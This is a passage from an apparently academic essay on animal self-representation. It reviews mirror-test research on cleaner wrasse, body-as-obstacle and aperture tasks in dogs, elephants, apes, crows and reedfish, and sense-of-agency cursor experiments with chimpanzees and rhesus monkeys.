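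The fish might merely have learned to tolerate a familiar face. Wrasse get used to a neighbour in the next territory but become aggressive again if it disappears and comes back, so the researchers used this behaviour as a test. They let eight fish get used to a neighbour in the next tank, hid it for a day, then showed them a picture with its face. The fish attacked the picture 9.1 times on average, compared with 17.5 times for a stranger and 1.5 times for their own face after a similar break from the mirror. But these fish had lived with a mirror for months and with that neighbour for about four days, so they might have attacked their own face less only because it was much more familiar.

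The last experiment is harder to explain this way. Eight fish that had lived with a mirror for a week, but had never been marked, saw a photograph of themselves with a brown spot on the throat. Six of them scraped their own throats. None did so when they saw a photograph of themselves without the spot, or one of a familiar fish with it. Familiarity might explain why a fish doesn't attack a picture, but not why it scrapes its own throat. These fish also had nothing under their skin, which answers the objection that they could feel the mark.

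The numbers are small. One fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three passed with a single scrape each. The researchers also always showed each fish the marked photograph of itself a day before the unmarked one. Still, a single scrape is better evidence than it sounds, because the fish rarely scrape their throats otherwise. In the 2022 study, the 14 fish with ordinary brown marks never scraped their throats in a combined 28 hours without a mirror.

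The photographs do not rule out a role for movement matching. The fish attacked their own picture before they had seen a mirror, so they had to learn their faces from their reflections. Kohda and colleagues suggest that a wrasse first matches movements to work out that the reflection is its own, and then remembers the face. If so, Mitchell's explanation may be right about how the fish learns to recognise itself, but it is not enough to explain what the fish can do afterwards.

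### Public and private self-awareness

The psychologist Alain Morin distinguishes two kinds of self-awareness. Public self-awareness is attention to features of oneself that others can also observe, such as behaviour and appearance. Private self-awareness is attention to features that others cannot observe, such as emotions, sensations, goals and memories. Matching one's movements to a reflection requires only the public kind. Kohda's group argued that a fish that recognises its own photograph must be using a mental image of its face, and that this is private self-awareness.

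Morin (2023) rejected this conclusion in *Self-awareness in fish?*. He pointed out that the researchers had observed scraping and a lack of aggression, and inferred the mental image. Ruling out movement matching does not establish that the fish uses a mental image, because there may be another mechanism nobody has thought of. He argued that even if the fish has such an image, this is only one tiny aspect of private self-awareness and does not show that the fish has access to its emotions, goals or thoughts. He also objected that wild fish never encounter mirrors or photographs of themselves. This point matters less, because the question is what the fish can represent, and experimenters often need artificial situations to find that out.

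Morin's first objection is only partly convincing. The fish must have stored something about its face, or it could not have told one motionless picture from another. Whether to call this a mental image is largely a matter of terminology. His second objection is stronger. The wrasse also remembers its neighbours' faces, and nobody takes that as evidence that it attends to its own mind. The memory of its own face differs because it is connected to the fish's body, so the wrasse scrapes its throat when it sees a spot on the throat in a picture of itself. That connection is important, but it concerns the fish's appearance, which others can also see. The experiments show that the fish uses a stored representation of itself, but not that it is aware of having one.

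In their 2025 review, Kohda and colleagues still describe the wrasse as having private self-awareness, but they separate this from the abilities that Gallup associated with it. They think private self-awareness may be necessary for understanding other minds or imagining one's own past and future, but that an animal can have it without either ability. This makes their claim easier to defend, but it also means we can infer less about the rest of the fish's mind from its passing the test.

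### Knowing its size

Another possibility is that the wrasse remembers only its face, as a by-product of its skill at recognising the faces of others. In *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024) tested whether the fish also know how big they are. Size matters to these fish because the larger rival usually wins a fight. The researchers showed 15 fish photographs of strangers that were 10% larger than the viewer, the same size, or 10% smaller. Eight of the fish then lived with a mirror for a week, while the other seven did not. Afterwards, all 15 saw a new set of photographs.

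Before they got a mirror, the fish displayed aggressively at photographs of smaller, equal-sized and larger strangers for about the same length of time. After a week with the mirror, they displayed less at the larger and equal-sized strangers than at the smaller ones. Fish without a mirror stayed as aggressive as before. A partition kept the fish from seeing the photograph and the mirror at the same time, but those with a mirror often swam back and forth between the two, most of all when the stranger was larger. Kobayashi and colleagues think the fish were checking their own size before deciding whether to fight.

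If this is right, the fish took information about its body from the mirror and used it to make a decision about a rival, which goes well beyond scraping off a spot. But the evidence is weaker than the evidence from the photographs of faces. The fish rarely attacked, so the researchers measured aggression by how long a fish faced the picture with its fins spread when it first approached. The difference between sizes appeared when they analysed the second round for the mirror group alone, where size explained 14% of the variation and differences between individual fish explained 74%. The claim requires that the mirror changed how the fish responded to size, and the full analysis did not show this. The mirror was also available throughout the test, so the fish did not need to remember their size for long.

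The paper nevertheless concludes that the fish have goals, intentions and an internal standard of size, and that they are the first animals other than humans shown to have private self-awareness. These conclusions go far beyond what this experiment can support.

### Fish marked before they had seen a mirror

All these fish had lived with a mirror for at least a week before their mark tests. *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, November 2025) describes what happens without this preparation. The researchers marked nine fish on the throat, uncovered a mirror the next morning, and filmed them. Seven fish attacked their reflections, for between half a minute and half an hour. They then mostly kept their distance for a while. When they approached again, they looked at the reflection while tilting their bodies or lining them up with it. Six of the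 nine scraped their throats within two hours, the quickest about half an hour after first seeing the mirror. In each case the scraping began after these testing movements had stopped. Another fish scraped later, and two never did.

The researchers concluded that earlier studies had misread the odd behaviour on days three to five. They think the fish already knew by then that the reflection was their own and were investigating the mirror itself. On days three and four, three fish carried pieces of shrimp 10 to 25 centimetres up, dropped them beside the mirror, and followed them down, touching the glass with their mouths. Sogawa and colleagues suggest that the fish were checking whether objects other than themselves also moved in the mirror. The researchers filmed five fish with shrimp but no mirror to see whether wrasse do this anyway, but the paper's main text does not report the result.

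The researchers infer from the speed of the scraping that the fish already had a sense of self before they saw a mirror. They compare the fish to people from communities without mirrors, who recognise themselves within minutes, and argue that learning by association would take longer. But learning can be fast, and other experiments suggest that the species can form a lasting memory after a single event. A wrasse in a small tank can also see its reflection almost constantly.

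The result was not entirely new either. In the 2022 study, five of nine fish marked before they had seen a mirror also scraped within two hours, though less often than experienced fish. Kohda and colleagues said then that the finding could be used as evidence for or against self-recognition. Gallup and Anderson had proposed that an animal new to mirrors should not pass straight away, since it has not had time to work out whose reflection it is. The authors now treat much the same observation as evidence for self-awareness. Both readings depend on how quickly a fish that recognises itself should learn, and there are no good comparisons. Gallup's original study tested only two chimpanzees that were new to mirrors, for 30 minutes.

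A weaker version of the inference is sound. A fish might learn from a mirror that the reflection is its own, but not how to scrape its throat on a rock. It must already have had some representation of its body that it could connect to the reflection. De Waal would agree, since he thinks every animal needs some concept of itself to move around.

### Replication

Gallup and Anderson asked for results from other laboratories, and the lack of them is still the weak point in the evidence. Researchers new to the project ran the 2022 replication, but in the same laboratory, and later collaborators have worked with the original group. A PubMed search finds mirror studies of this species only from Kohda's group, though an outside replication may exist that the search missed. By the group's own count, 37 of 38 fish have passed. A result that consistent should be easy to reproduce, and throat-scraping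 takes less judgement to score than a dolphin's movements. Until another laboratory tries, though, a peculiarity of this group's fish or methods could be affecting the results without anyone realising.

### What the wrasse separates

If the results hold up, recognising oneself in a mirror does not require a large brain. It also seems to be separate from general intelligence. Ravens do as well as chimpanzees on a test of self-control but have failed the mark test, while a fish with an ordinary brain passes it. The wrasse's other abilities make this evidence less clear, since it can delay gratification and uses predators as protection against aggressive fish. Kohda and colleagues suggest that the wrasse gets so much practice from some 2,000 encounters a day with other fish that it develops unusual insight within a narrow area of life. If so, its success reflects its ability in that area more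 than its overall intelligence.

Evidence from humans provides some independent support for the separation. Children recognise themselves in mirrors long before they can tell that someone else has a false belief, and some kinds of brain damage remove self-recognition but leave the understanding of other minds intact.

The wrasse result therefore weakens the mirror test as evidence that intelligent lineages evolved a special kind of self-representation. Such lineages may still have one, because an ape could represent far more about itself than a fish does and still pass the same test. Kohda's group proposes that fish, birds and mammals inherited self-awareness from a common ancestor, but supporting that would need evidence from many more species.

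The experiments show a limited kind of unity. The fish connects a remembered face with the position of its throat and with the movement of rubbing its throat against a rock. Perhaps it also connects its body size with a decision to fight. Nobody has shown that any of this is connected to what the fish remembers doing or to what it knows about its own knowledge. The evidence that wrasse keep track of what they ate and when comes from separate experiments.

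Researchers could first test the connection by letting a fish see a parasite-like mark on its throat in the mirror, then covering the mirror before the fish could scrape. If it scraped its throat an hour later, with the mirror still covered, it would have remembered the mark as something on its own body. If it scraped only after seeing its reflection again, its self-recognition might depend on seeing the image.

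## Tests of whether an animal knows its own body is in the way

In a body-as-obstacle task, the experimenter sets a problem that an animal can solve only by moving its own body. For example, the animal may have to hand over a mat it is standing on. Unlike the mirror test, these tasks don't require the animal to see well, care about marks or work out how mirrors behave. An animal that steps off the mat and tries again may have represented its body as a heavy thing in a particular place. Or it may have followed a simpler rule, such as moving whenever it gets stuck, so the experiments include controls to distinguish the two explanations.

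### The toddler task

The idea goes back to an observation by the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. An experimenter sits a toddler on a blanket and asks for the blanket. In a later version, the experimenter attaches a mat to the back of a toy shopping cart and asks the child to push the cart to a parent. The child has to stand on the mat to reach the handle, and the child's weight stops the cart from moving. Children start to pass at 18 to 24 months, about the age when they recognise themselves in mirrors. Younger children stay on the blanket and eventually give up.

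Moore and colleagues gave toddlers both the cart task and the mark test in 2007. Children who did better on one tended to do better on the other, even after allowing for age, but the correlation was fairly low. The researchers thought that 21-month-olds solved the cart task more by trial and error than by insight.

Children learn other facts about their bodies at other ages. *That dog won't fit* notes that at five months they can tell a live film of their own legs from one of another child's. *Touching! An Augmented Reality System for Unveiling Face Topography* describes how some children of around two still try to climb into a miniature toy car. Children of that age can usually get off the blanket, so a child may know that its body is in the way without reliably taking its size into account.

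### Elephants on a mat

In *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, Dale and Plotnik (2017) adapted the cart task for 12 female Asian elephants in northern Thailand, aged 4 to about 40. They tied a stick to a rubber mat with a metre of rope. The elephant walked onto the mat, picked up the stick and tried to pass it to a person in front. To do so, it first had to take all its weight off the mat.

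The experiment had two control conditions. In one, the stick was loose, so the elephant could hand it over with its back feet still on the mat. If elephants had simply learned to leave the mat before handing things over, they should have left it here too. In the other, an experimenter tugged the mat by its rope while the elephant passed a pile of flip-flops from its right to its left. This tested whether elephants leave the mat because they dislike it moving underfoot. Each elephant did 48 trials of each kind, in four sessions of 12.

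| Condition | Average number of trials in which the elephant left the mat (out of 48) | First session only (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Stick tied to the mat | 42.3 | 9.5 |
| Loose stick | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Experimenter tugs the mat | 12.1 | 4.4 |

Six of the 12 elephants succeeded on their first trial. Eight elephants did the main test before the loose-stick control, but they left the mat in only about 4 of the 48 control trials, so they had not formed a habit of stepping off. It is harder to rule out that the elephants stepped off because the mat felt uncomfortable when it was pulled. They left the mat a quarter of the time when a person tugged it, and a person cannot pull as hard as an elephant. Dale and Plotnik reply that elephants' feet are so sensitive that any tug should bother them if tugging were the problem.

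The bigger gap in the controls is that the loose stick never got stuck, so an elephant that shifts position whenever something won't budge would leave the mat in the main test and stay on it in both controls. In the toddler experiments, researchers could replace the child on the mat with a heavy weight to test whether children moved only when their own body was the obstacle. Dale and Plotnik could not find an object heavy enough to replace an elephant.

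### Dogs and a toy that would not move

Dogs are weak enough to be tested with the missing control, in which the object is fixed to the ground. Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, had owners ask their dogs to hand over a rope toy while the dogs were on a small mat. In the test, the researchers attached the toy to the mat. In the main control, they attached a similar toy to a hook in the ground at the mat's edge. The toy was stuck in both cases and the dogs could not see the difference, but stepping off the mat would free it only in the test.

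The researchers started with 54 dogs and ended with 32. Five would not hand over an unfamiliar object even when it was loose. Five more stepped off when an experimenter tugged the mat under their paws, and the researchers excluded them so that fear of a moving surface could not explain the result. Six pulled the hook out of the ground, and another six dropped out for reasons such as inattention or filming problems.

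On the first trial, 27 of the 32 dogs left the mat when the toy was attached to it, compared with 14 when the toy was attached to the ground. They also left sooner, and more often with the toy still in their mouths, and they usually kept trying to hand it over after leaving. When the toy was attached to the ground, dogs tended to let go of it before walking off, as though they had given up. Dogs that simply left whenever they were stuck would not show these differences.

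The toy on the hook could move only about five centimetres, so a dog that kept hold of it could not go far. Lenkei and colleagues therefore also timed when the hind feet left the mat, since a dog could lift those off in either condition. Over all four trials the hind feet left sooner in the test, but the difference was not significant on the first trial alone. The dogs also got faster after the first trial, so learning may explain part of the overall effect.

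### Whether a rule about pressure is enough

These controls exclude two simple rules, leaving when stuck and leaving when the mat moves, but not a combination of the two. The dog was not pulling when the experimenter tugged the mat, and the mat stayed still when the dog pulled the toy on the hook. The dog's own pull lifted the surface under its paws only in the test. A dog that steps off whenever its pulling disturbs the ground beneath it would behave as these dogs did without representing its weight.

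Even this rule would involve some self-representation, because the dog must connect what its jaws are doing with what its paws feel. This is a small example of the integration a unified self-model requires, but it is much less than knowing that one's body is a heavy object that can hold things down.

The psychologist Ivan Khvatov proposes standards for telling these apart in *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation* (2026). He considers the evidence strong if an animal moves out of the way before it has obviously failed, and does the same with new objects and new mechanical arrangements. If it moves only after feeling resistance, the evidence is merely suggestive. By this standard the mat experiments are suggestive. The elephants tugged about 11 times a minute, and their longest trials lasted nearly a minute, so at least sometimes they pulled repeatedly before moving. Neither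 experiment gave the animals a second kind of obstacle. Researchers could test a dog that had learned to step off the mat by having it open a door it was leaning against. Knowing that its body was in the way would help the dog, but a rule about pressure from below would not, because it would feel no lift under its paws.

A study of 15 chimpanzees and 11 gorillas at a Dutch zoo comes closer to showing anticipation. Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas*, gave the apes a food box with a lid on top. When the box was on a pole, an ape had to climb onto the lid, then shift its weight off the lid while lifting it. Chimpanzees succeeded in 98% of attempts and gorillas in 97%, with no human giving commands. When the box hung from ropes, the apes could sit on its flat top or on the wobbly ropes beside it. They spent less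 time on top of this box than on a similar one with open holes, where sitting on top did not matter. They may have been keeping off the lid so that they could open it.

But the apes had already practised with the lidded box on the ground, where they could learn to open it from the side. They worked in groups, so they could copy one another, and they may have moved because they felt the lid pressing against them. They also always had the lidded box before the one with holes, so they may have sat on the one with holes more because they had become used to climbing on boxes.

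### Fitting through an opening

Size can be an obstacle as well as weight. An animal can avoid getting stuck in a burrow or under a fence by first judging whether it fits. Most experiments on this give the animal a choice of openings, or a single opening that the experimenter makes smaller.

Dogs seem to make this judgement in advance. *Body size awareness matters when dogs decide whether to detour an obstacle* describes an earlier experiment in which dogs approached openings that were too small more slowly than openings that were big enough. The dogs saw only one opening at a time, so they could not have been comparing it with a larger one beside it. In the later experiment, they chose between a short route through an opening and a long way round, and again seemed to take their size into account. *Wistar Male Rats (Rattus norvegicus domestica) Are Aware of Their Dimensions* reports that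 cats and dogs hesitate more at low openings than at narrow ones, while rats and ferrets treat the two alike. The paper suggests that body shape and way of life explain the difference. Ferrets, for instance, are burrowers.

Khvatov and his colleagues have tested a wide range of animals by giving them a partition with several holes, only some of which they can fit through. In *Hooded Crows (Corvus cornix) May Be Aware of Their Own Body Size*, some crows chose a hole they could fit through even when it had a smaller area than the others, though learning remains a possible explanation. Rats picked the only usable hole before touching the partition. Ratsnakes learned by trial and error which holes were too small, which is weaker evidence of body awareness because an animal can remember that a hole is too small without knowing anything about its own size.

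An animal that simply takes the biggest hole will prefer bigger gaps whether or not it is aware of its own size. *Influence of agility training on body-size and object solidity perception*, published in January 2026, nevertheless lists this preference among the signs of size awareness. The reedfish, a long, bottom-dwelling fish with poor eyesight, provides better evidence. In *Body Size Awareness and Modular Self-Representation in Reedfish (Erpetoichthys calabaricus)*, Khvatov (2025) first offered eight fish three round holes, 17, 22 and 27 millimetres across. All three were big enough, and the fish chose among them at random.

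Khvatov then offered the fish one small hole they could get through and two long slits that had a larger area but were only 7 millimetres wide. The fish first approached the openings at random, but almost always tried to enter the one they could fit through. Each of these trials followed two in which the larger openings were the usable ones, so the fish could not have succeeded by always choosing the largest opening or always choosing the smallest. Khvatov concludes that they judged the fit at close range, probably by touch and by sensing water movements around the head.

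However, the fish could have chosen correctly in this second experiment if they had learned to avoid very narrow gaps, without comparing the gaps with their own bodies. The openings they could use were all at least 17 millimetres across at their narrowest, while those they could not use were all 7 millimetres. The fish were also all about the same length. Under Khvatov's own standards, published the following year, choices should vary with the size of the individual animal, which this design could not show.

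The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to change the animal's body. A dog wearing a bulky padded jacket would still try doorways that were now too narrow if it followed a rule based on the width of the gap. If it represented its own width, it should start to hesitate at those doorways once it noticed the change, including ones it had not yet tried in the jacket. This test is similar to the experiment in which a robot lost part of a leg and worked out a new way to walk.

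### Comparison with the mirror test

If self-representation were a single ability that the mirror test measured well, the same species should pass both kinds of test. Several do not.

| Species | Evidence from obstacles or openings | Evidence from mirrors |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Succeeds in 98% of attempts at the box on the pole | Many individuals pass |
| Gorilla | Succeeds in 97% of attempts at the same box | Very few pass |
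| Asian elephant | Steps off the mat in 88% of trials | One clear pass |
| Dog | 27 of 32 step off the mat on the first trial | Fails, though it may pass a scent version |
| Hooded crow | Some choose a hole they can fit through | No sign of self-recognition |
| Rat | Chooses the only usable hole before touching it | No sign of self-recognition |

The dog result shows that an animal can fail the mirror test and still use information about its own body to solve a problem. Even on the deflationary reading, a dog that connects its own pull with the lift under its paws is using such information. So a failed mirror test cannot show that a species lacks a self-model.

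Vanhooland and colleagues also gave their apes small handheld mirrors. Two of the 15 chimpanzees clearly used them to examine themselves, including Erika, who inspected and tried to drain an abscess on her nose. None of the 11 gorillas did so convincingly, although they held the mirrors up to their faces. This weakens the suggestion that gorillas fail mirror tests because they avoid looking at faces, at least when the mirror is small, and makes their success with the box more striking.

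Lenkei and colleagues go further and conclude that self-representation is an array of more or less connected skills, which different species can have in different combinations. Khvatov similarly proposes separate modules for size, weight, appearance and control of one's actions. But in most of the mismatches in the table, the animals pass the bodily test and fail the mirror test. A single ability could produce that pattern if the mirror test were harder, as it probably is for most animals.

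Khvatov's case would be stronger if an animal showed the opposite mismatch. The cleaner wrasse is a good candidate, since it reliably passes the mirror test and could take a slightly modified reedfish test. If it recognised its own face but kept trying to swim through gaps that were too small, difficulty alone would not explain both mismatches.

Researchers have also given the same individuals both tests. If both depend on a single ability, those who do well on one should do well on the other, as toddlers do to some extent. Among the apes, Vanhooland and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.12). This is little evidence for separate abilities, because nearly every ape did well with the box and only two showed clear self-recognition, so scores varied too little for a correlation to appear even if both tests depend on one ability.

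## Tests of whether an animal knows what it is causing

An elephant that steps off a mat has taken its body into account. It would also benefit from knowing what it causes, such as whether a branch cracked because the elephant leaned on the tree or because something else is moving nearby. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for registering that one's own action caused an event. Some people with schizophrenia lose this sense at times and feel that they don't control their actions. The best-known experiment on agency in chimpanzees adapts a test developed for these patients.

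### The comparison mechanism

The standard explanation of how a brain tells what it has caused is the comparator model, described in *Measuring embodiment*, a review of research on artificial limbs. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also produces an internal copy, called an efference copy. A predictive model uses this copy to work out how the movement should look and feel. The brain then compares the prediction with the actual sensory input. If they match, the brain treats the event as something it caused.

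When you move your eyes, the image sweeps across the retina, but the room seems to stay still because the brain predicts the change from its command to the eye muscles. If you press gently on the side of one eye with a finger, the image moves in much the same way, but the room seems to jump because the brain sent no such command and so did not predict the change.

As a formula:

predicted sensation = f(efference copy, current state of the body)

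error = |actual sensation − predicted sensation|

Here f is the predictive model, and the brain treats an event as self-caused when the error is below some threshold.

Suppose a chimpanzee rolls a trackball so that a cursor should move right at 10 centimetres a second, and its brain tolerates an error of up to 1 centimetre. The table shows what happens after half a second. The numbers are invented for illustration.

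| Cursor | Predicted position | Actual position | Error | Treated as self-caused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, no delay | 5 cm right | 5 cm right | 0 cm | Yes |
| Its own, delayed by 0.2 seconds | 5 cm right | 3 cm right | 2 cm | No |
| A recording that moves left | 5 cm right | 5 cm left | 10 cm | No |
| Its own, delayed by 0.2 seconds, after practice | 3 cm right | 3 cm right | 0 cm | Yes |

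The delayed cursor fails the threshold, but it fits the prediction much better than the recording does. So an animal that has to choose between the two could get the right answer by picking the one with the smaller error. The last row assumes that the predictive model can learn, as it seems to in people. *Time perception and the experience of agency* describes experiments in which people got used to a delay between an action and its effect. Afterwards, their sense of having caused the effect depended mostly on whether it came at the usual time, and very little on how soon it followed the action.

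### Chimpanzees

In experiments that Takaaki Kaneko and Masaki Tomonaga published in 2011, three adult female chimpanzees learned to steer a cursor into targets with a trackball. Each chimpanzee then saw two identical cursors. She controlled one, and the computer moved the other by replaying one of her earlier games. At the end of each round, she got a bit of apple or a raisin if she touched the cursor she had been controlling.

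All three animals scored above 90%, according to *I control therefore I am*, a news agency report on the study (Banguet and Hood, 2011). Guessing would give 50%. Live Science's *Amazing! Chimps Play Video Games and Grasp Who's Who* gives the figure as 99%. Because the distractor replayed the animal's own movements, she could not find the answer by recognizing her style of steering.

The chimpanzees might still have chosen by some other visible difference between the cursors. In a second experiment, the researchers compared normal rounds with rounds in which they had disconnected the trackball. In the disconnected rounds, both cursors replayed earlier movements, one from a cursor the chimpanzee had controlled and the other from a distractor. A chimpanzee that chose by appearance should have done equally well in both kinds of round, while one that chose by control should have done well only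 when the trackball worked. Kaneko and Tomonaga concluded that the animals were monitoring their own control.

In the third experiment, the researchers tested only their best performer, adding a short delay between the trackball and the cursor or tilting the cursor's direction of movement. Live Science reports that performance fell below chance. The comparator model predicts a drop only to chance, because a chimpanzee that can't tell which cursor is hers should still be right half the time. To do worse, she must prefer the wrong one. Perhaps the replay, which headed smoothly for a target, now matched what she was trying to do better than her own cursor did, but with only one animal tested, this is a guess.

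Other results from Kaneko's project fit that guess fairly well. In *Relative Contributions of Kinematical Information and Goal Representation*, Kaneko and Tomonaga (2010) found that chimpanzees took longer to identify their own cursor when the distractor was heading for the same target, but people did not. In his summary of the project for KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, Kaneko concludes that chimpanzees judge which cursor is theirs mainly by whether it goes where they meant it to go and make little use of its exact path, whereas people use both.

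People are sensitive to the steps between an action and its result. In *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016) taught participants that each of two finger movements produced a particular tone. Later, a robot hand also moved when the participant did, using either the same finger or a different one. The researchers measured the sense of agency indirectly, by how close together in time the action and the tone seemed. The expected tone increased this apparent closeness only when the robot had moved the same finger as the participant.

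But a good result can also make people feel more in control than they are. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), participants used two keys to steer a dot into a square. When the computer ignored wrong key presses, participants had less control over the dot, but they performed better and reported a stronger sense of agency. So chimpanzees and people may differ only in how much they rely on goals, and this reliance is no reason to deny that chimpanzees have a sense of agency.

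Some chimpanzees appear to recognise themselves in delayed video, despite the effect of delay on the cursor task. Hirata, Fuwa and Myowa (2017), in *Chimpanzees recognize their own delayed self-image*, put stickers on the heads and faces of five chimpanzees and showed them video of themselves, live or delayed by up to four seconds. Three of the five consistently removed stickers while watching the delayed video, and did so much less often with control videos that did not show their current state. Even a delayed video shows a chimpanzee with stickers on its face, whereas the cursor is a plain white shape that a chimpanzee can identify as its own only by how it moves.

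### Rhesus monkeys

Couchman (2012), in *Self-agency in rhesus monkeys*, gave a similar task to four male rhesus monkeys and 40 undergraduates. They moved a cursor with a joystick while a distractor partially matched their movements, then picked the cursor they had controlled. University at Buffalo's *Rhesus Monkeys Have a Form of Self Awareness* (2011) reports that both species chose correctly more often than chance. Beating chance is a weaker result than the chimpanzees' 90%, because a monkey that is right only slightly more than half the time can do it over enough trials. It also doesn't mean the monkeys did as well as the students.

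A distractor that partly matches the joystick's movements is an odd one, because the monkey partly controls it. This problem is worse in a later study of six monkeys, described in Pacific Standard's *The Monkeys Know What's Up*, where the distractor sometimes moved at random and sometimes moved exactly opposite to the joystick. The monkey causes every movement of the opposite-moving cursor, just as it does with the normal one. If it prefers the normal one, it is choosing the cursor that moves as expected, not the only cursor it controls.

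Monkeys can learn to expect a cursor to move opposite to their hand. Capuchins learned to use a reversed joystick about as quickly as a normal one. Researchers could give a monkey long practice with a reversed joystick and then let it choose between a normal cursor and a reversed one. If it now chose the reversed cursor, it would be comparing the cursors' movements with a learned prediction, as the comparator model requires, rather than just with the direction of its hand.

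Smith, Shaw and colleagues (2021) asked about causation more directly in *Launch! Self-agency as a Discriminative Cue for Humans (Homo sapiens) and Monkeys*. Rhesus monkeys and humans saw something launch on a screen and had to sort the launches into two categories, according to whether their own response had controlled them. The task can't be explained to a monkey, so both species learned it by trial and error. It is closer to asking "did you do that?" than a choice between cursors is, although a monkey might answer by noticing whether the launch came straight after its response.

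### Simpler explanations

A chimpanzee can feel her hand rolling the ball and see which cursor moves in step with it. She could choose correctly by comparing the felt and seen movements, without an efference copy or a prediction. Mitchell proposed the same kinaesthetic-visual matching for the mirror test. The disconnected trackball does not rule it out, because neither cursor matched the felt movement in those rounds. A better control would be a motorised joystick that moved the animal's hand and the cursor together, so that the felt and seen movements matched but the animal had sent no command. If it still picked that cursor, it would have been matching sensations.

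These animals earned food for choosing the cursor they controlled, so they probably learned only that touching a cursor they control brings food. That would explain why they report their control but not how they detect it, because they still have to work out which cursor they control to follow the rule. Reward is a stronger objection to claims about what monkeys care about or think about unprompted. Edwards, Rottman and colleagues (2014), in *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations*, gave capuchins a machine that certain objects activated. The monkeys spontaneously tried out objects when activation brought food, but did not test new ones when it had brought only lights and sounds. They may have had little interest in causes for their own sake.

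Reward could also influence the choice of cursor, because a cursor about to hit the green target rectangle is a sign of food, and an animal might pick whichever cursor looks most likely to hit it. That would explain why chimpanzees have trouble when both cursors head for the same target. It doesn't explain how they score above 90% against replays of their own successful games, unless the replays usually reached the target later. The delay and tilt results are more worrying, because on this explanation an animal should choose a replay that hits the target over a cursor that misses it.

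The last explanation is that the brain does make predictions, but only within the circuit that moves the hand. Such a circuit could compare each command with its result and correct the movement without making the outcome available to the rest of the animal. Kaneko's results suggest that this partly happens in chimpanzees. Their brains registered errors in the cursor's path and used them to correct the steering, but these errors had little influence on which cursor the chimpanzees picked as their own. Kaneko suspects that chimpanzees and people differ at the stage where the individual becomes explicitly aware of a mismatch.

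Still, a purely local prediction cannot explain the choices. The chimpanzee controls the cursor by rolling a ball, then reports her control by touching the screen, so information from the first action must reach the second. This is integration on a small scale, like the dog's link between its jaws and its paws.

### Why the monkeys' success matters for mirrors

Rhesus monkeys succeeded with the cursor, so an inability to connect what they see with what they do is unlikely to explain why untrained monkeys failed the mark test. The result supports the view that they have trouble with mirrors in particular. Couchman suggested that they may simply be biased against mirrors.

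The result is also a problem for Mitchell's explanation of the mirror test. If matching movements were enough to pass, monkeys that can match a cursor to their hand should pass easily. But the two tasks differ. A cursor doesn't look like a monkey, so it is unlikely to trigger the social behaviour that a reflection does. The monkeys were also trained and rewarded on the cursor task, while most monkeys in mirror studies were only given a mirror. And to touch a mark, an animal must know which part of its body corresponds to the marked part of the image, which the cursor task never requires.

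*Control over self and others' face* distinguishes between noticing an error in something one assumes one controls, such as one's own arm, and exploring to find out what one controls. An animal faced with two cursors has to explore, as does an animal that makes odd movements at a mirror. The monkeys can evidently do this when the task is suitable, so if they don't test contingencies at the mirror, the reason may be a lack of interest more than a lack of ability.

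### Predicting a movement and representing an agent

Couchman went further and suggested that monkeys that recognise themselves as the cause of certain actions probably also understand that they are entities independent of their environment. The experiment doesn't support this, because a monkey can choose a cursor by representing only that this cursor goes with this movement. It doesn't have to represent a single individual who is moving the cursor now, shook a branch this morning, and could do something else instead.

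Even newborn babies can tell their own touch from an outside one. In *Sense of Self in Baby Chimpanzees*, Itakura, Izumi and colleagues describe a study in which human newborns turned towards a touch with open mouths more often when it came from outside than when they touched themselves. Babies do this more than a year before they recognise themselves in mirrors. They may not need an efference copy, since touching yourself produces two sensations at once, one in the hand and one where the hand lands. Some theorists think the evolution of selves began with the ability to tell self-caused sensations from external ones, though even flies have this ability.

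Research on humans makes a similar distinction. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* separates the feeling of agency, an immediate sense of control that accompanies a movement, from the judgement of agency, a later and more explicit assessment of whether one was responsible. Like a judgement of agency, a chimpanzee's choice of cursor comes after the movement. But human judgements also draw on beliefs and context, and the cursor tasks provide no evidence that the chimpanzee's choice does.

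Control can affect an animal's learning as well as its movements. In *Agency rescues competition for credit assignment among predictive cues*, animals that controlled the events they were learning about learned differently from animals that experienced them passively. But the researchers reproduced the basic effect in a simulated learner that had no representation of itself, just by making it give more weight to outcomes that were better than expected.

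Better evidence would come from transfer between parts of the body. Researchers could train a monkey to sort launches by whether its hand caused them, then test it on events that it sometimes causes with its foot or voice. If it had learned a rule about its hand, it would have to learn the new task from scratch. If it sorted the new events correctly from the first few trials, it would probably be representing something that its hand, foot and voice have in common, and the obvious candidate is the monkey itself. The cursor experiments tested only primates, but this design would also work for a crow using its beak and feet.

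An animal that represents itself as an agent might also class itself with the other agents it meets. Chimpanzees clearly respond to others as agents. *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* (Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues, 2026) reports that chimpanzees interacting with virtual competitors responded more strongly to those shaped like animals than to geometric shapes. Whether a competitor moved by itself made no significant difference. Chimpanzees therefore seem to identify other agents largely by how they look. In the cursor task, however, they identified their own actions by control, with no body on the screen, so the two abilities may have little to do with each other.

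## Tests of whether an animal tracks its own knowledge and its own past

An animal that plans has to predict the results of its actions, so a self-model that guides planning would have to cover what the animal knows and what it has done, as well as its body. Suppose a jay has hidden food in dozens of places and is deciding where to fly. If it represents its body, it can work out whether its beak will reach into a crevice. But the flight is wasted if the jay has already emptied that crevice, and may be wasted if it has forgotten what was there and is only guessing.

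Metacognition is keeping track of one's own knowledge, and episodic memory is memory for particular events in one's own past. Researchers usually call such memory in animals "episodic-like" because animals cannot report whether they relive the event.

### Declining a test

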